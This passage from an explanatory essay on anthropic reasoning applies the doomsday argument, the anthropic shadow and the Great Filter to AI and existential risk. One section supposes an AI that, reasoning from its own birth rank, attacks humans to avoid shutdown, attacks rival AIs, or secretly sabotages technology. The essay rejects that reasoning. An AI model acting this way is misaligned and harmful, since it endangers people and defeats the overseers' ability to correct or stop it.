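Neal also proposes limiting the choice by requiring that two reasoners of different kinds who share all their information reach the same conclusion about the world. Suppose a human and an early AI system both know that 2×10¹¹ humans will ever live, but do not know whether there will be a billion machine minds or 10²⁰. If the human counts only humans, the odds between the two totals do not change. If the AI system counts only machines, it shifts the odds towards the smaller total by a factor of 10¹¹. Under SSA, they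 can agree if both count humans and machines together, which shifts the odds towards the smaller total by a factor of about 500 million. People who use SSA and expect to discuss the future with AI systems therefore have a reason to include them in the class of observers. But it is hard to know where to draw the limits of the class, because it must include everyone with whom one would expect to agree.

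### Intelligent bacteria and conscious machines

SSA can also bear on whether machines are conscious. *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, a forum post, argues that if conscious AI systems will fill the future, any given observer should expect to be one of them. We are humans instead, which suggests that AI systems may not be conscious. The post's author gives this idea little weight.

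A commenter on the post adds a numerical example in which two universes each contain 10¹¹ humans who create an AI that kills them. In one universe the AI multiplies into 10⁵⁰ conscious systems, and in the other it is not conscious. Under SSA, a human who starts with even odds becomes almost certain that the AI is not conscious, at odds of about 10³⁹ to 1. Yet if both universes exist, half of the humans who reason this way are wrong. Another commenter replies that only about one observer in 10³⁹ is wrong if the AI systems are counted too. That is true, but those systems know that they are conscious machines, so their correct answers don't show how reliable the reasoning is for humans.

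Neal uses the example of bacteria to show why SIA and FNC avoid this result. Earth has roughly 10²¹ times as many bacteria as humans. SSA, with all intelligent observers in the class, lowers the odds on the unlikely theory that all bacteria are intelligent by a factor of 10²¹, since you would probably be a bacterium if it were true. SIA first raises the odds by the same factor because the theory adds so many observers, then lowers them again because so few of those observers are human, which leaves the odds unchanged. FNC gives the same answer in one step, because whether bacteria are intelligent doesn't affect the chance that a human with your memories exists.

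The same reasoning applies to machine minds. All four outcomes in the table contain exactly one person with the forecaster's birth rank, so SIA and FNC leave the probabilities of those outcomes unchanged, whether or not the machines are conscious. This assumes that the machines do not create simulated people with memories like ours, and that the number of civilisations at our stage is the same in every outcome. If that number varies, SIA can change forecasts about AI.

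### Lives or moments

Even people who agree on which beings to include can count them differently. Bostrom's strong self-sampling assumption applies SSA to observer-moments, short stretches of an observer's experience, instead of whole observers. In his example, the only person who ever exists spends two hours in one room and one hour in another, and cannot remember which room he is in. At any moment he should assign probability 2/3 to being in the first room, but counting whole observers cannot give this answer because he is the only one.

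The choice of what to count affects the doomsday argument even without machines. If we are about halfway through all human births, humanity has about 700 years left. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption* (2012), a forum post, compares this with an estimate based on years lived. Life expectancy at birth was little more than ten years for most of history, so people in the past account for a smaller share of experience than of births. The post estimates that humans have lived 1 to 2 trillion person-years. If we are also about halfway by this measure, a population of 7 billion would live through the other half in only about 200 years.

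The choice between counting lives and counting moments could matter much more for machines. Bostrom suggests dividing experience into equal amounts of subjective time, so that a mind running on a faster computer has more observer-moments per second. Suppose one AI system takes over and runs for a billion years at a million times human speed. It adds only one life to the 200 billion human lives, so counting lives barely lowers the estimated probability of this outcome. But it adds 10¹⁵ years of experience. If humans live 2 trillion person-years in total, counting moments makes our position about 500 times less likely than it would be after extinction without successors. A forecaster who counts lives might therefore expect one long-lived machine to take over rather than a large population of machines, simply because of the unit of counting.

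Pereira goes further and weights each moment by the size of the mind that has it. Animals greatly outnumber humans, so if many of them are conscious and every moment counts equally, being human is already very surprising. Pereira replies that a human may have much more conscious experience than a mouse, just as water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, although there are more countries than oceans. Pereira acknowledges that it is an open question whether this is enough to make human experience typical. Answering it would require a way to measure the amount of consciousness in a mind, perhaps like the one proposed by integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a unified whole.

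The same weighting leads to Pereira's argument against superintelligent AI, meaning AI at least as far above the cleverest human in intelligence as that human is above a mouse. If one such system is built, many probably will be, and their experience would then far outweigh ours. Since we should expect our own experience to be fairly typical, Pereira concludes that such systems will probably never be built. This conclusion is about intelligent species in general, so humanity could be an exception. It also makes human-level AI somewhat less likely, just as learning that a road is less than 100 miles long makes it less likely to be at least ten miles long.

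Pereira considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. A few superintelligent systems might coexist with us, but they could still outlast us and make up most of the total. Computers might use their power to simulate human-like minds, but Pereira doubts that this would produce enough of them. AI might never be conscious, as the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument suggests. Searle imagines someone who knows no Chinese following written rules to produce correct answers in Chinese, and concludes that a computer running a program likewise understands nothing. Pereira replies that individual neurons don't understand anything either, yet brains are conscious.

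Pereira's argument identifies no obstacle to building such an AI, and direct evidence that such an AI exists would outweigh the argument. Anyone who still accepted the weighting after seeing that evidence would have to conclude that such systems are unconscious, or that too few civilisations build them or keep them running long enough for their experience to dominate.

### Classes without consciousness

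Brewer and colleagues do not think a reference class needs any connection to consciousness. A geologist can use one rock to learn about rocks in general without supposing that any rock is conscious. The reference class is the set of things that the rock can represent. They therefore say we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether dogs, ants, aliens or large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) are conscious.

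This is helpful for many questions about rocks and planets, but it does not settle how to count machines. The product that related our species to the genus *Homo* under FIC can also relate humans to all minds:

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{all}}}=\frac{N_{\text{human}}}{N_{\text{all}}}\times\frac{1}{N_{\text{human}}}$$

The first factor on the right is the human share of all minds. In the takeover outcome it is about 2×10⁻⁹, which accounts for the whole difference between the two SSA columns of the table. A forecaster who wants to know only how many humans will live can leave machines out, but one who wants to know whether machines will outnumber us has to include them and therefore keep the first factor.

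If observers need not be conscious, unconscious machines might count too. An unconscious AI system could presumably run the program that Brewer and colleagues give their imagined professor, using its own records. If that is enough to make it an observer, FIC penalises a takeover by 10²⁰ machines whether or not they feel anything, and Pereira's opponents cannot avoid this result by denying that AI is conscious. If it is not enough, we still need to define an observer.

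### When an AI system counts itself

AI systems could also apply the doomsday argument to themselves. In a forum argument from 2025, a hypothetical AI accepts SSA and counts only AI systems as observers. It would be 95% confident that the total number of such systems will be less than 20 times the number so far, and would see about a 50% chance that the number never doubles again. If the number has been growing exponentially, the AI would expect its kind to end within a few doublings. Including humans makes little difference once machines greatly outnumber them. An AI can hardly avoid a gloomy forecast by leaving machines out of the class of observers, as a human can, because it would be leaving itself out.

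An AI that believed this might act dangerously. If it wanted to survive, it might attack humans because they could shut it down, or attack other AI systems because it thinks they are using up a limited supply of observers. If it wanted to help people, it might secretly sabotage technology or restrict human freedom to prevent the expected disaster.

This scenario depends on the AI accepting SSA, because SIA and FNC do not produce the forecast. It also requires a way to count AI systems. A single model can run as many copies and hold a huge number of conversations, so an AI that counts models will get a very different rank from one that counts conversations. The total could also be small without a catastrophe, because people might stop making new systems or replace many small ones with a few that last a long time.

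Treating observers as a limited supply is also a mistake. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives probabilities for how many observers there will be, but destroying rival systems does not remove any of the dangers that might end the series of observers. Bostrom likewise denies that SSA gives anyone a reason to believe in paranormal causation.

The forum argument includes a rough estimate that this kind of reasoning adds 0.1% to the risk of catastrophe. The estimate is the product of eight guesses, one of which is a 10% chance that the doomsday argument is valid for AI systems. That guess should not be included, since an AI could act on an invalid argument, a point made in the forum argument itself. Removing it would raise the estimate to about 1%, but the other seven guesses are no more reliable, and an AI might be less likely to accept an invalid argument.

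An AI that did accept SSA would also have better evidence than its own rank about the total number of observers. Doubling the total only halves the probability of a given rank. Reliable information about planned data centres could easily outweigh that.

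## Does having survived so far show that the danger is small?

*Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years without an asteroid, volcano or war killing everyone. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people will underestimate the risk of such disasters if they judge it by the historical record. Their reason is that nobody could have found any other record, because a disaster that left no observers cannot appear in any observer's past. They call the possible histories hidden in this way the anthropic shadow.

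In their simplest model, a supervolcano may erupt during some past period of a million years. Their example is an eruption like Toba's in Indonesia, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people 74,000 years ago. Let $P$ be the chance of an eruption and $Q$ the chance that humans survive one. For anyone alive afterwards, the probability that an eruption happened is

$$P(\text{eruption}\mid\text{we exist})=\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

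If the chance of an eruption in a given period, $P$, is 0.5 and the chance that humanity survives one, $Q$, is 0.1, then eruptions happen in half of all periods but in only one in eleven of those that leave survivors. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say that the true chance is 5.5 times the 1/11 that survivors would estimate from their past. This factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero, so they don't trust historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

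Ćirković and colleagues apply the model mainly to natural hazards known from traces on Earth. Hardly any of the large known impact craters are recent. This fits the model, but it fits equally well with large impacts being rare. Astronomers can also look for dangerous asteroids directly, which avoids the survivorship bias in Earth's record. Ćirković and colleagues note that for most man-made dangers, it is hard to get any statistics from deep history.

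### Eight decades of danger

Nuclear weapons have existed for about eight decades. Suppose they carry either a 20% or a 1% chance of ruin per decade, where ruin means that nobody is left, and a forecaster finds the two figures equally likely. The chance of surviving eight decades is 0.8⁸, or 17%, at the higher risk and 0.99⁸, or 92%, at the lower. Survival is therefore 5.5 times as likely if the risk is low. (The match with the 5.5 in the volcano model is a coincidence.)

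SIA and FNC both give this full weight. If the lower risk is correct, the expected number of people in the forecaster's position is 5.5 times as high, and so is the chance that someone with the forecaster's memories exists. The probability that the lower risk is correct therefore rises from 50% to 85%, and the forecaster's estimate of the risk in the next decade falls from 10.5% to 3.9%.

SSA can leave the odds at 1:1, but only under three conditions. There must be many planets like ours, so that some people survive whichever figure is right. The risk must be the same on all of them, because otherwise most survivors would live on the safer planets. And the reference class must contain only people alive at our stage, after eight decades of danger. Everyone in that class has survived, whatever the risk was, so being in it doesn't favor either figure.

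Brewer and colleagues illustrate FIC with a computer that simulates a universe and then describes a random inhabitant, or reports that there are none. The number of planets affects how likely the computer is to describe somebody. If the universe has one planet and only people alive after the eight decades are eligible, the computer is 5.5 times as likely to describe somebody at the lower risk as at the higher one. If the universe has a million planets, it will describe somebody at either level of risk.

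Even with many planets, SSA gives a different answer if the reference class includes past people. Suppose 100 billion people lived on each planet before the danger began, and 8 billion live on each surviving planet now. People alive now make up 1.3% of the class at the higher risk and 6.9% at the lower, so being one of them is 5.2 times as likely at the lower risk.

| Rule and reference class, with many planets at equal risk | Odds in favour of the lower risk |
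|---|---|
| SIA or FNC | 5.5 to 1 |
| SSA or FIC, people alive now | 1 to 1 |
| SSA or FIC, with 8 billion past people per planet added | 3.3 to 1 |
| SSA or FIC, with 100 billion past people per planet added | 5.2 to 1 |

FNC would also give 1 to 1 if the universe were so vast that someone with the forecaster's memories was certain to exist at either level of risk. Adding future people to the reference class brings back the doomsday argument, which favours the higher risk because a higher risk makes futures shorter.

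Even a complete anthropic shadow leaves the forecaster's estimate at 10.5%, the same as before anyone looked at the record. Popular versions of the argument can suggest that the danger is greater than that. The forum post *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* warns that we look at history through "alive-tinted glasses", which can make even tiny odds of survival look like certainty. That is a reason to ignore our survival when estimating the danger, but it doesn't give us grounds to think the odds really were tiny.

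### Two effects that cancel

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the volcano calculation leaves out a piece of evidence. Survivors do tend to find fewer past eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel.

The cancellation is exact. Suppose $Q$ is again 0.1 and the record covers eleven periods with one eruption, which humans survived. Humans are 281 times as likely to survive all eleven periods if the chance of an eruption per period is 1/11 than if it is 1/2. Among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely at the higher chance, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives 72 to 1 in favour of the lower chance. One head in eleven coin flips would also favour a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by 72 to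 1, so the record needs no correction.

The coin-flipper was never in danger of not existing. Thomas addresses this difference by imagining Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who studies Earth's record from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out life on Earth. Yet if they share all their information about Earth's history, they differ only in that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Neither fact is more likely at one eruption rate than at another, so Jack should trust the record if Jill should.

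People who find the shadow convincing often have survivorship bias in mind. Thomas describes a researcher, David, who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because David would have found centenarians anyway. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet. SSA with only present people in the reference class treats us like the centenarians David sought out. But nobody sought out a surviving planet and then placed us on it, so it is hard to see why we should reason that way.

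Armstrong's post *Anthropics made easy?* makes the same point about the Cold War. We were more likely to survive if the Cold War was safe, so our survival raises the probability that it was safe but doesn't prove it.

Anyone who accepts the doomsday argument will object that Jill should match her confidence to the known chances before she learns who she is, not afterwards as Thomas assumes. Learning who she is would then raise her estimate of the risk of deadly eruptions. But that correction comes from the number of observers. Jill would have to make it too, even though an eruption on Earth could never have prevented her from existing.

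The dispute affects some practical estimates. In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders will not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays have produced more violent collisions here and on the Moon for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because of the anthropic shadow, since we could not have observed a history in which the Earth was destroyed. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom limit how often cosmic disasters could happen without relying on our survival. If such disasters were frequent, observers would mostly live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They infer, with 95% confidence, that the average time between disasters is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas includes our survival as evidence and raises this minimum to 4.5 billion years,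 so leaving it out lowered the estimate by less than a factor of two.

### Near misses and partial disasters

The eight-decade example assumed that a disaster kills everyone, but most disasters would leave many survivors. A commenter on the forum post *We live in the luckiest timeline* argues that a nuclear war would have cut the world's population by 25% at worst. Suppose that is right, and that the 20% and 1% figures are chances of such a war. At the higher risk, most people alive after eight decades would then live in a world that had been through one. Finding ourselves in a world without one favours the lower risk by 4.4 to 1, even under SSA with only present people in the reference class. If the war killed three quarters of humanity instead, the ratio would be 2.2 to 1.

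A possible reply comes from a commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics*, another forum post, who guesses that after a war that killed a billion people, a tenth as many people would be interested in anthropic reasoning. If the reference class includes only people with that interest, the evidence shrinks to about 1.5 to 1. But the estimated danger of nuclear war then depends on how many people would still care about the subject afterwards, which is a strong reason to distrust such a narrow class.

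Near misses are informative whichever anthropic rule one uses, because we are comparing only histories that have survivors. Suppose a decade without a nuclear war has a 40% chance of including a near miss if the risk is high and a 5% chance if it is low. If three of eight such decades had near misses, the record favours the higher risk by 51 to 1. Under SIA, survival then reduces this to about 9 to 1. A record with no near misses would have favoured the lower risk by 39 to 1, before counting survival. In this example, the record of near misses changes the odds much more than survival does.

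It is much harder to say how close a past crisis came to disaster. In a 2021 podcast quoted in *Nuclear war anthropics*, the host Julia Galef says she would have given many nuclear near misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, about a 25% chance of leading to war. Ten independent crises with those odds would leave only a 6% chance of avoiding war. Galef takes results like this as a sign that her estimates are wrong, and the philosopher Toby Ord agrees that they may be.

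The post asks why neither of them mentions the anthropic shadow, which could explain why estimates that look reasonable individually seem too high when combined. A commenter answers that survivors should expect the most probable explanation of their survival. Ten crises with a 2% chance of war each would leave an 82% chance of escape, so escaping favours the 2% figure over a higher one by about 15 to 1. The crises might also have been less independent than they seemed. In *The Precipice*, Ord says that selection effects do not seem to have distorted the historical record much, but adds that only a handful of papers have studied the question.

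### From past technologies to AI

People who doubt that AI is dangerous sometimes point out that earlier technologies did not destroy us. The anthropic shadow is a weak reply, because survival stops counting as evidence only under the narrow conditions described above. A stronger reply is that surviving earlier technologies is evidence about the danger of those technologies rather than the danger of AI.

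Surviving nuclear weapons is evidence about AI only if the two risks have something in common, such as how competently humans handle dangerous technology. Suppose high competence gives the 92% chance of surviving the nuclear age and low competence the 17% chance, and that the two are equally likely beforehand. If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone when competence is high and a 30% chance when it is low, surviving the nuclear age lowers the estimated risk from AI from 17.5% to about 9%. If AI risk depends mostly on technical problems, and those chances are instead 15% and 20%, the estimate falls only to about 16%. The choice of anthropic rule may matter little here. Competence probably varies between species. If so, most survivors belong to competent species, and even SSA with only present people in the reference class would count our survival as evidence.

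*Nuclear fine tuning*, a forum essay, extends the anthropic shadow to dangers we have already faced that would have left far fewer people alive. But any threat from AI systems able to kill everyone is recent, so there is hardly any record for a selection effect to distort. If the risk is either 20% or 1% per decade, surviving two years favours the lower figure by only 1.04 to 1, even under SIA.

Dynomight, in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, gives the example of someone who takes up juggling chainsaws while climbing without ropes, and announces after a few months that it must be safe. A friend might answer, "If you'd died, you wouldn't be here." Dynomight thinks the friend really means that the hobby was very likely to be dangerous from the start, and that a few months without an accident are too little evidence to change that judgment. But Dynomight thinks 62 uneventful years should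 modestly lower our estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war. Someone with strong technical reasons to fear AI can likewise accept that survival is evidence and remain worried. AI accidents that cause limited harm could change that person's mind much faster, in either direction, because people will be there to study what went wrong and what stopped it from getting worse.

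## Does the empty sky mean that the main danger lies ahead?

Human history covers only one civilisation, but astronomers can look for others, and so far they have found none. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, puts the number of stars in the observable universe at about 10²² and notes that many solar systems are much older than ours. Self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could settle the galaxy within a couple of million years. Yet everything we see looks lifeless. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, call this the Fermi observation.

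In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) concluded that some obstacle, which he called the Great Filter, makes it extremely rare for dead matter to produce a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. His path to such a civilisation starts with a suitable star system, then a self-copying molecule, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage and an explosion of colonies. At least one of these steps must be much less likely than it looks, but the Fermi observation doesn't show which. Eleven hurdles with a one-in-a-hundred chance each would be enough, because only one attempt in 10²² would pass them all.

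The filter's position matters because we have passed some of the steps and not others. If the early filter, the part behind us, lets through only one star in 10²², most civilisations that reach our stage could go on to expand and the sky would still look empty. If it lets through one in 10¹⁹, about 1,000 civilisations in the observable universe reach our stage, and nearly all of them must fail to expand. The easier it was to reach our stage, the worse our prospects are. Hanson points out that this reasoning starts from an observation about space, whereas the doomsday argument starts from our place among all humans.

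### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom hopes that probes will find Mars sterile. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it would probably have started on millions of planets in the galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the main obstacle. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than bacteria, because they would rule out more of the early steps as the main obstacle. Finding life would mean much less if it had travelled between Earth and Mars on meteorites.

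A late filter, one that comes after our stage of development, has to stop almost every civilisation that reaches it. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilisations would escape them by luck. The collapse of a society isn't enough either, since its successors could try again a thousand years later, a short delay on a planet's timescale. Bostrom thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and that nearly always leads to disaster.

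Some scientists have taken life's early appearance on Earth as a sign that it starts easily. Hanson shows why this is weak evidence with the example of a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so the burglar almost always fails. When he does succeed, each of the three hardest locks takes an average of only 0.20 to 0.24 hours. Similarly, only planets that complete every step toward intelligent life in time produce anyone to study their history, so a step that took a few hundred million years on Earth might normally take far longer than the age of the universe.

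Biologists disagree about whether there were any such hard steps. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes a rival view in which intelligent life appeared when it did because Earth's environment became suitable in stages, not because a series of unlikely evolutionary steps took that long. If that view is right, and planets like Earth are common, more of the filter has to lie ahead.

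### Uncertainty about how life begins

Astronomers often estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate of star formation, the fraction of suitable planets with life and the average lifespan of a detectable civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the Fermi observation seems paradoxical only because people use a single best guess for each factor. In their toy example, the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4×10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

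The real uncertainty is much greater than in this example. Nobody knows how life begins, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that the rate at which it forms could span 200 or more powers of ten. Using a broad range for this rate and rough ranges for the other factors, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before taking the empty sky into account. The average number of civilisations per galaxy is still 27 million, because a few possibilities with very many civilisations dominate the average.

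Accounting for the Fermi observation raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6%, and the second to between 39% and 85%. The low ends come from failed searches for radio signals, and the high ends from the strongest assumption, that nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy. Under that assumption, the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of about 10³⁷, while the median lifespan of civilisations stays at about a million years. The evidence mostly changes whichever factor was already most uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the empty sky is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

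This depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that civilisations at our stage almost never expand, and a 99% chance that they are common. An empty sky rules out a universe in which they are common and usually expand. The forecaster had put most of their probability on that universe, so the chance that civilisations almost never expand rises from 10% to 92%. For a second forecaster, who thinks there is only a 50% chance that civilisations are common, it rises from 10% to 18%. Sandberg and colleagues argue that biology supports something like the second forecaster's doubt. Their conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than about seven powers of ten.

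It could also change if the factors are linked. Sandberg and colleagues treat them as independent, but cite Häggström and Verendel's result that strong enough correlations affect the Great Filter argument. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that civilisations are common and a 50% chance that they usually expand. If the two are independent, the empty sky raises the chance that civilisations rarely expand from 50% to 67%. If whatever makes civilisations common also tends to make them last, so that there is a 90% chance that they are either both common and expansive or neither, the same evidence raises the chance to 91%. With an equally strong link in the opposite direction, the chance rises only to 53%. Sandberg and colleagues tested two possible causes of correlation, gamma-ray bursts and the spread of life between planets, and found modest effects.

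If the filter is mostly behind us, that removes one reason for pessimism, but it does not imply that we are safe, as Sandberg warns in his popular summary, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*.

### One civilisation or a thousand

All of this leaves out what we might learn about the early steps from our own existence. Bostrom thinks we learn very little, since observers would find themselves on a planet with intelligent life however rare such planets were. But under SIA, our existence is evidence that the early steps are easy.

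In *SIA doomsday*, Katja Grace (2010) uses this difference to argue that the filter is probably ahead. Grace compares three possible worlds with three planets each. In the first world, the filter stops two planets before life appears, and in the second it stops two before intelligence appears. In the third, all three planets produce intelligent life, and the filter comes before space colonisation. If the worlds are equally probable beforehand, SIA gives the third a probability of 3/5, since it contains three of the five civilisations at our stage.

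Larger numbers make the effect much stronger. Suppose a region of space is so vast that one expanding civilisation in it would probably be too far away for us to notice. Either one civilisation in the region reaches our stage and expands, or 1,000 reach our stage and one expands. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, our chance of expanding starts at about 50%. Under SIA, the second possibility becomes 1,000 times as likely as the first, which cuts our chance to about 0.2%. This calculation ignores simulated people and assumes that an expanding civilisation would not have prevented ours from arising.

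FNC gives the same result, but the answer under SSA depends on the reference class. The table assumes that 10¹¹ people have lived in each civilisation by the time it reaches our stage.

| Rule and reference class | Odds in favour of 1,000 civilisations | Chance that ours expands |
|---|---|---|
| SIA or FNC | 1,000 to 1 | 0.2% |
| SSA or FIC, people up to our stage | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| SSA or FIC, with 10¹⁴ later people in the expanding civilisation added | 500 to 1 | 0.3% |
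| SSA or FIC, with 10¹¹ simpler creatures on each of 1,000 planets added | 500 to 1 | 0.3% |

The third row gives a pessimistic estimate for the same reason the doomsday argument does, and the size of the effect depends on how many people would live later. If expanding only doubles a civilisation's total number of people, our chance of expanding falls to 33%. The simpler creatures in the last row have the same effect as the caretakers in the ten-room building, bringing SSA's estimate close to SIA's.

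SIA cancels the doomsday argument but strengthens this one, and Grace explains why in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*. The doomsday argument compares histories that each contain one person with our birth rank. The possibilities compared here also differ in how many people are in our position, and SIA gives more weight to the ones with more people in it.

One objection is that we know too much about our planet for other civilisations to matter. Nobody on a distant planet could remember Earth's history, so there is only one place where we could be. The forum post *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* made this objection, which was later withdrawn. Suppose there are four planets, including Earth. An early filter would leave life on one of them, and a late filter would leave life on all four. The chance that Earth has life is 1/4 with the early filter and 1 with the late one.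 Finding ourselves on Earth therefore favours the late filter by 4 to 1, even though nobody elsewhere could be us.

Hanson had adopted SIA partly because it blocks the doomsday argument, so Grace's result was unwelcome. In the blog post *Very Bad News* (2010), Hanson wrote, "I now drastically increase my estimate of our existential risk", and became much keener on building refuges where some people could survive a catastrophe. Later that year, Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), argued that we should expect more extinction risk whether SIA, SSA or FNC is correct.

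This claim of agreement is too strong for SSA. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace explains that SSA raises our estimate of a filter step only when the stages on both sides of it are at least partly in the reference class. Someone whose reference class includes only people up to our stage can accept the rest of the argument and stay at 50%, as in the table's second row, though others may find such a narrow class hard to justify.

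### How strong the filter is

Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument, then disputed it in *SIA won't doom you*. Armstrong imagines two worlds with early filters and two with late ones. Within each pair, one world has twice as many civilisations at our stage as the other. If all four worlds are equally probable, SIA gives the world with more such civilisations in each pair twice the weight of the other, so a late filter remains as likely as before. With different priors, SIA even raises the probability of an early filter from 10% to 12%.

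Grace replied that the balance comes from giving early-filter universes more planets. For a universe of any given size, SIA still favours a late filter. This seems right, since there is no obvious reason why a universe with more planets should also have an earlier filter. The argument is harder to apply to infinite universes, which could contain infinitely many civilisations at our stage wherever the filter lies. A simple count of observers would then favour neither an early nor a late filter.

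Armstrong's point about timing weakens the argument more. Perhaps life everywhere needs billions of years to develop, so that 1,000 civilisations are reaching our stage at about the same time and all of them will soon expand. SIA favours this possibility as much as it favours a late filter. If a forecaster gives it a prior of 1% and splits the rest equally between the two original possibilities, our chance of expanding rises from 0.2% to 2.2%. A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that it would be a strange coincidence for civilisations to become common just when ours appears. That is a good reason for a low prior, but SIA multiplies the odds by 1,000, so even a low prior can matter.

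The example also assumed that exactly one civilisation expands, but the empty sky sets only a rough upper limit on that number. Suppose the region could hold up to 100 expanding civilisations without our noticing any, and that four cases are equally likely, in which the numbers that expand are 1 out of 1, 1 out of 1,000, 100 out of 100 and 100 out of 1,000. Our chance of expanding is then 53% before applying SIA and 9.6% afterwards. That is still a large drop, but 9.6% is 48 times the earlier 0.2%.

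Uncertainty can also make the result worse. Suppose one civilisation expands, and the number that reach our stage is equally likely to be 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a billion. Our chance of expanding is 11% without SIA and about one in 110 million with it. If the forecaster rules out more than 100 civilisations, the chance with SIA is 2.7%. The answer depends almost entirely on the largest number of failed civilisations the forecaster considers plausible. SIA shifts probability towards more civilisations at our stage, but most of the size of the effect comes from a part of the prior we know very little about.

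### Civilisations we cannot see

SIA gives more weight to hypotheses with more civilisations, which could include those where civilisations expand unseen. Suppose a forecaster starts with four hypotheses about civilisations at our stage: they are rare and go on to expand (60%), common and expand visibly (30%), common and almost always fail (5%), or common and expand in ways we cannot see (5%). The empty sky rules out visible expansion, which leaves 86% on rare civilisations and 7% on each of the other two hypotheses. If "common" means 1,000 times as many civilisations at our stage, SIA then reduces the 86% to less than 1% and raises the other two to about 50% each. Our chance of expanding falls from 93% to about 50%, a much smaller drop than in the case without hidden civilisations.

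Whether 5% is too generous for hidden expansion depends on astronomy and alien behaviour. Bostrom thinks it unlikely that civilisations are abundant but all stay hidden, because a single expansionist one could fill the galaxy. Hanson considers a "zoo" in which advanced civilisations leave natural-looking places untouched, but says they would have to agree on what to preserve and stop anyone who broke the rules. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) proposes that advanced civilisations are dormant, waiting for a colder universe in which they can do far more computing. Because that future could contain an enormous number of observers, the paper concludes that SIA supports the proposal, while SSA leads back to the doomsday argument. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) also discusses quiet expansion, and places the decisive filter before a civilisation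 can run self-extending industry in space.

Turchin (2020), in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, uses SIA to argue against the idea that life is rare. Panspermia is the spread of life from one planet to another, for example inside rocks knocked loose by impacts. If it works between stars, life that starts once could reach 10 billion habitable planets in a galaxy. Even if only one universe in a million allows this, SIA would make us 10,000 times as likely to be in such a universe as in one where life stays put. Our galaxy could then have many inhabited planets even if the origin of life is as improbable as Sandberg and colleagues allow. Turchin concludes that either the filter is ahead or many civilisations are hiding nearby, and regards both as dangerous.

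Civilisations at our own stage could go unnoticed without trying to hide. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that humanity's typical radio emissions would be detectable from only about 18 parsecs (59 light years), in a galaxy 100,000 light years across. A thousand civilisations like ours could be scattered through the galaxy without our having noticed any. This weakens the argument in the forum post *Annihilating aliens & Rare Earth suggest early filter* that we should see some young civilisations if they were common, and that their absence therefore suggests an early filter.

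### Staying home or dying out

If humanity has a 0.2% chance of expanding, the other 99.8% includes surviving without expanding as well as extinction. Hanson notes that travel between the stars may be much harder than it looks, in which case we could have good prospects of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system. Suppose a forecaster who accepts SIA thinks the difficulty of travel is three times as likely as self-destruction to be what stops civilisations like ours. Both explanations allow equally many civilisations at our stage, so SIA doesn't change their relative odds, and the forecaster puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. Commenters on Armstrong's post disagree about how reassuring this is. One expects that we would mostly face delays in reaching the stars, while another doubts that a species confined to Earth for thousands of years would last that long.

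Hanson's interest in refuges makes sense only if the late filter is a disaster that some people could survive by hiding. Refuges would not help if the filter is the distance between stars, and they might not help against a technology that defeats almost every civilisation, since some of those civilisations presumably built refuges too. A late filter also does not have to involve losing control to machines, because machines that took control and then spread through space would themselves count as an expanding civilisation.

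## What changes if an expanding civilisation would have prevented us from existing?

So far, other civilisations have mattered only as something astronomers might see. But if an expanding civilisation had reached the solar system a hundred million years ago and started using its planets, humans would probably never have evolved. Our existence would therefore be evidence about such civilisations even without astronomical observations.

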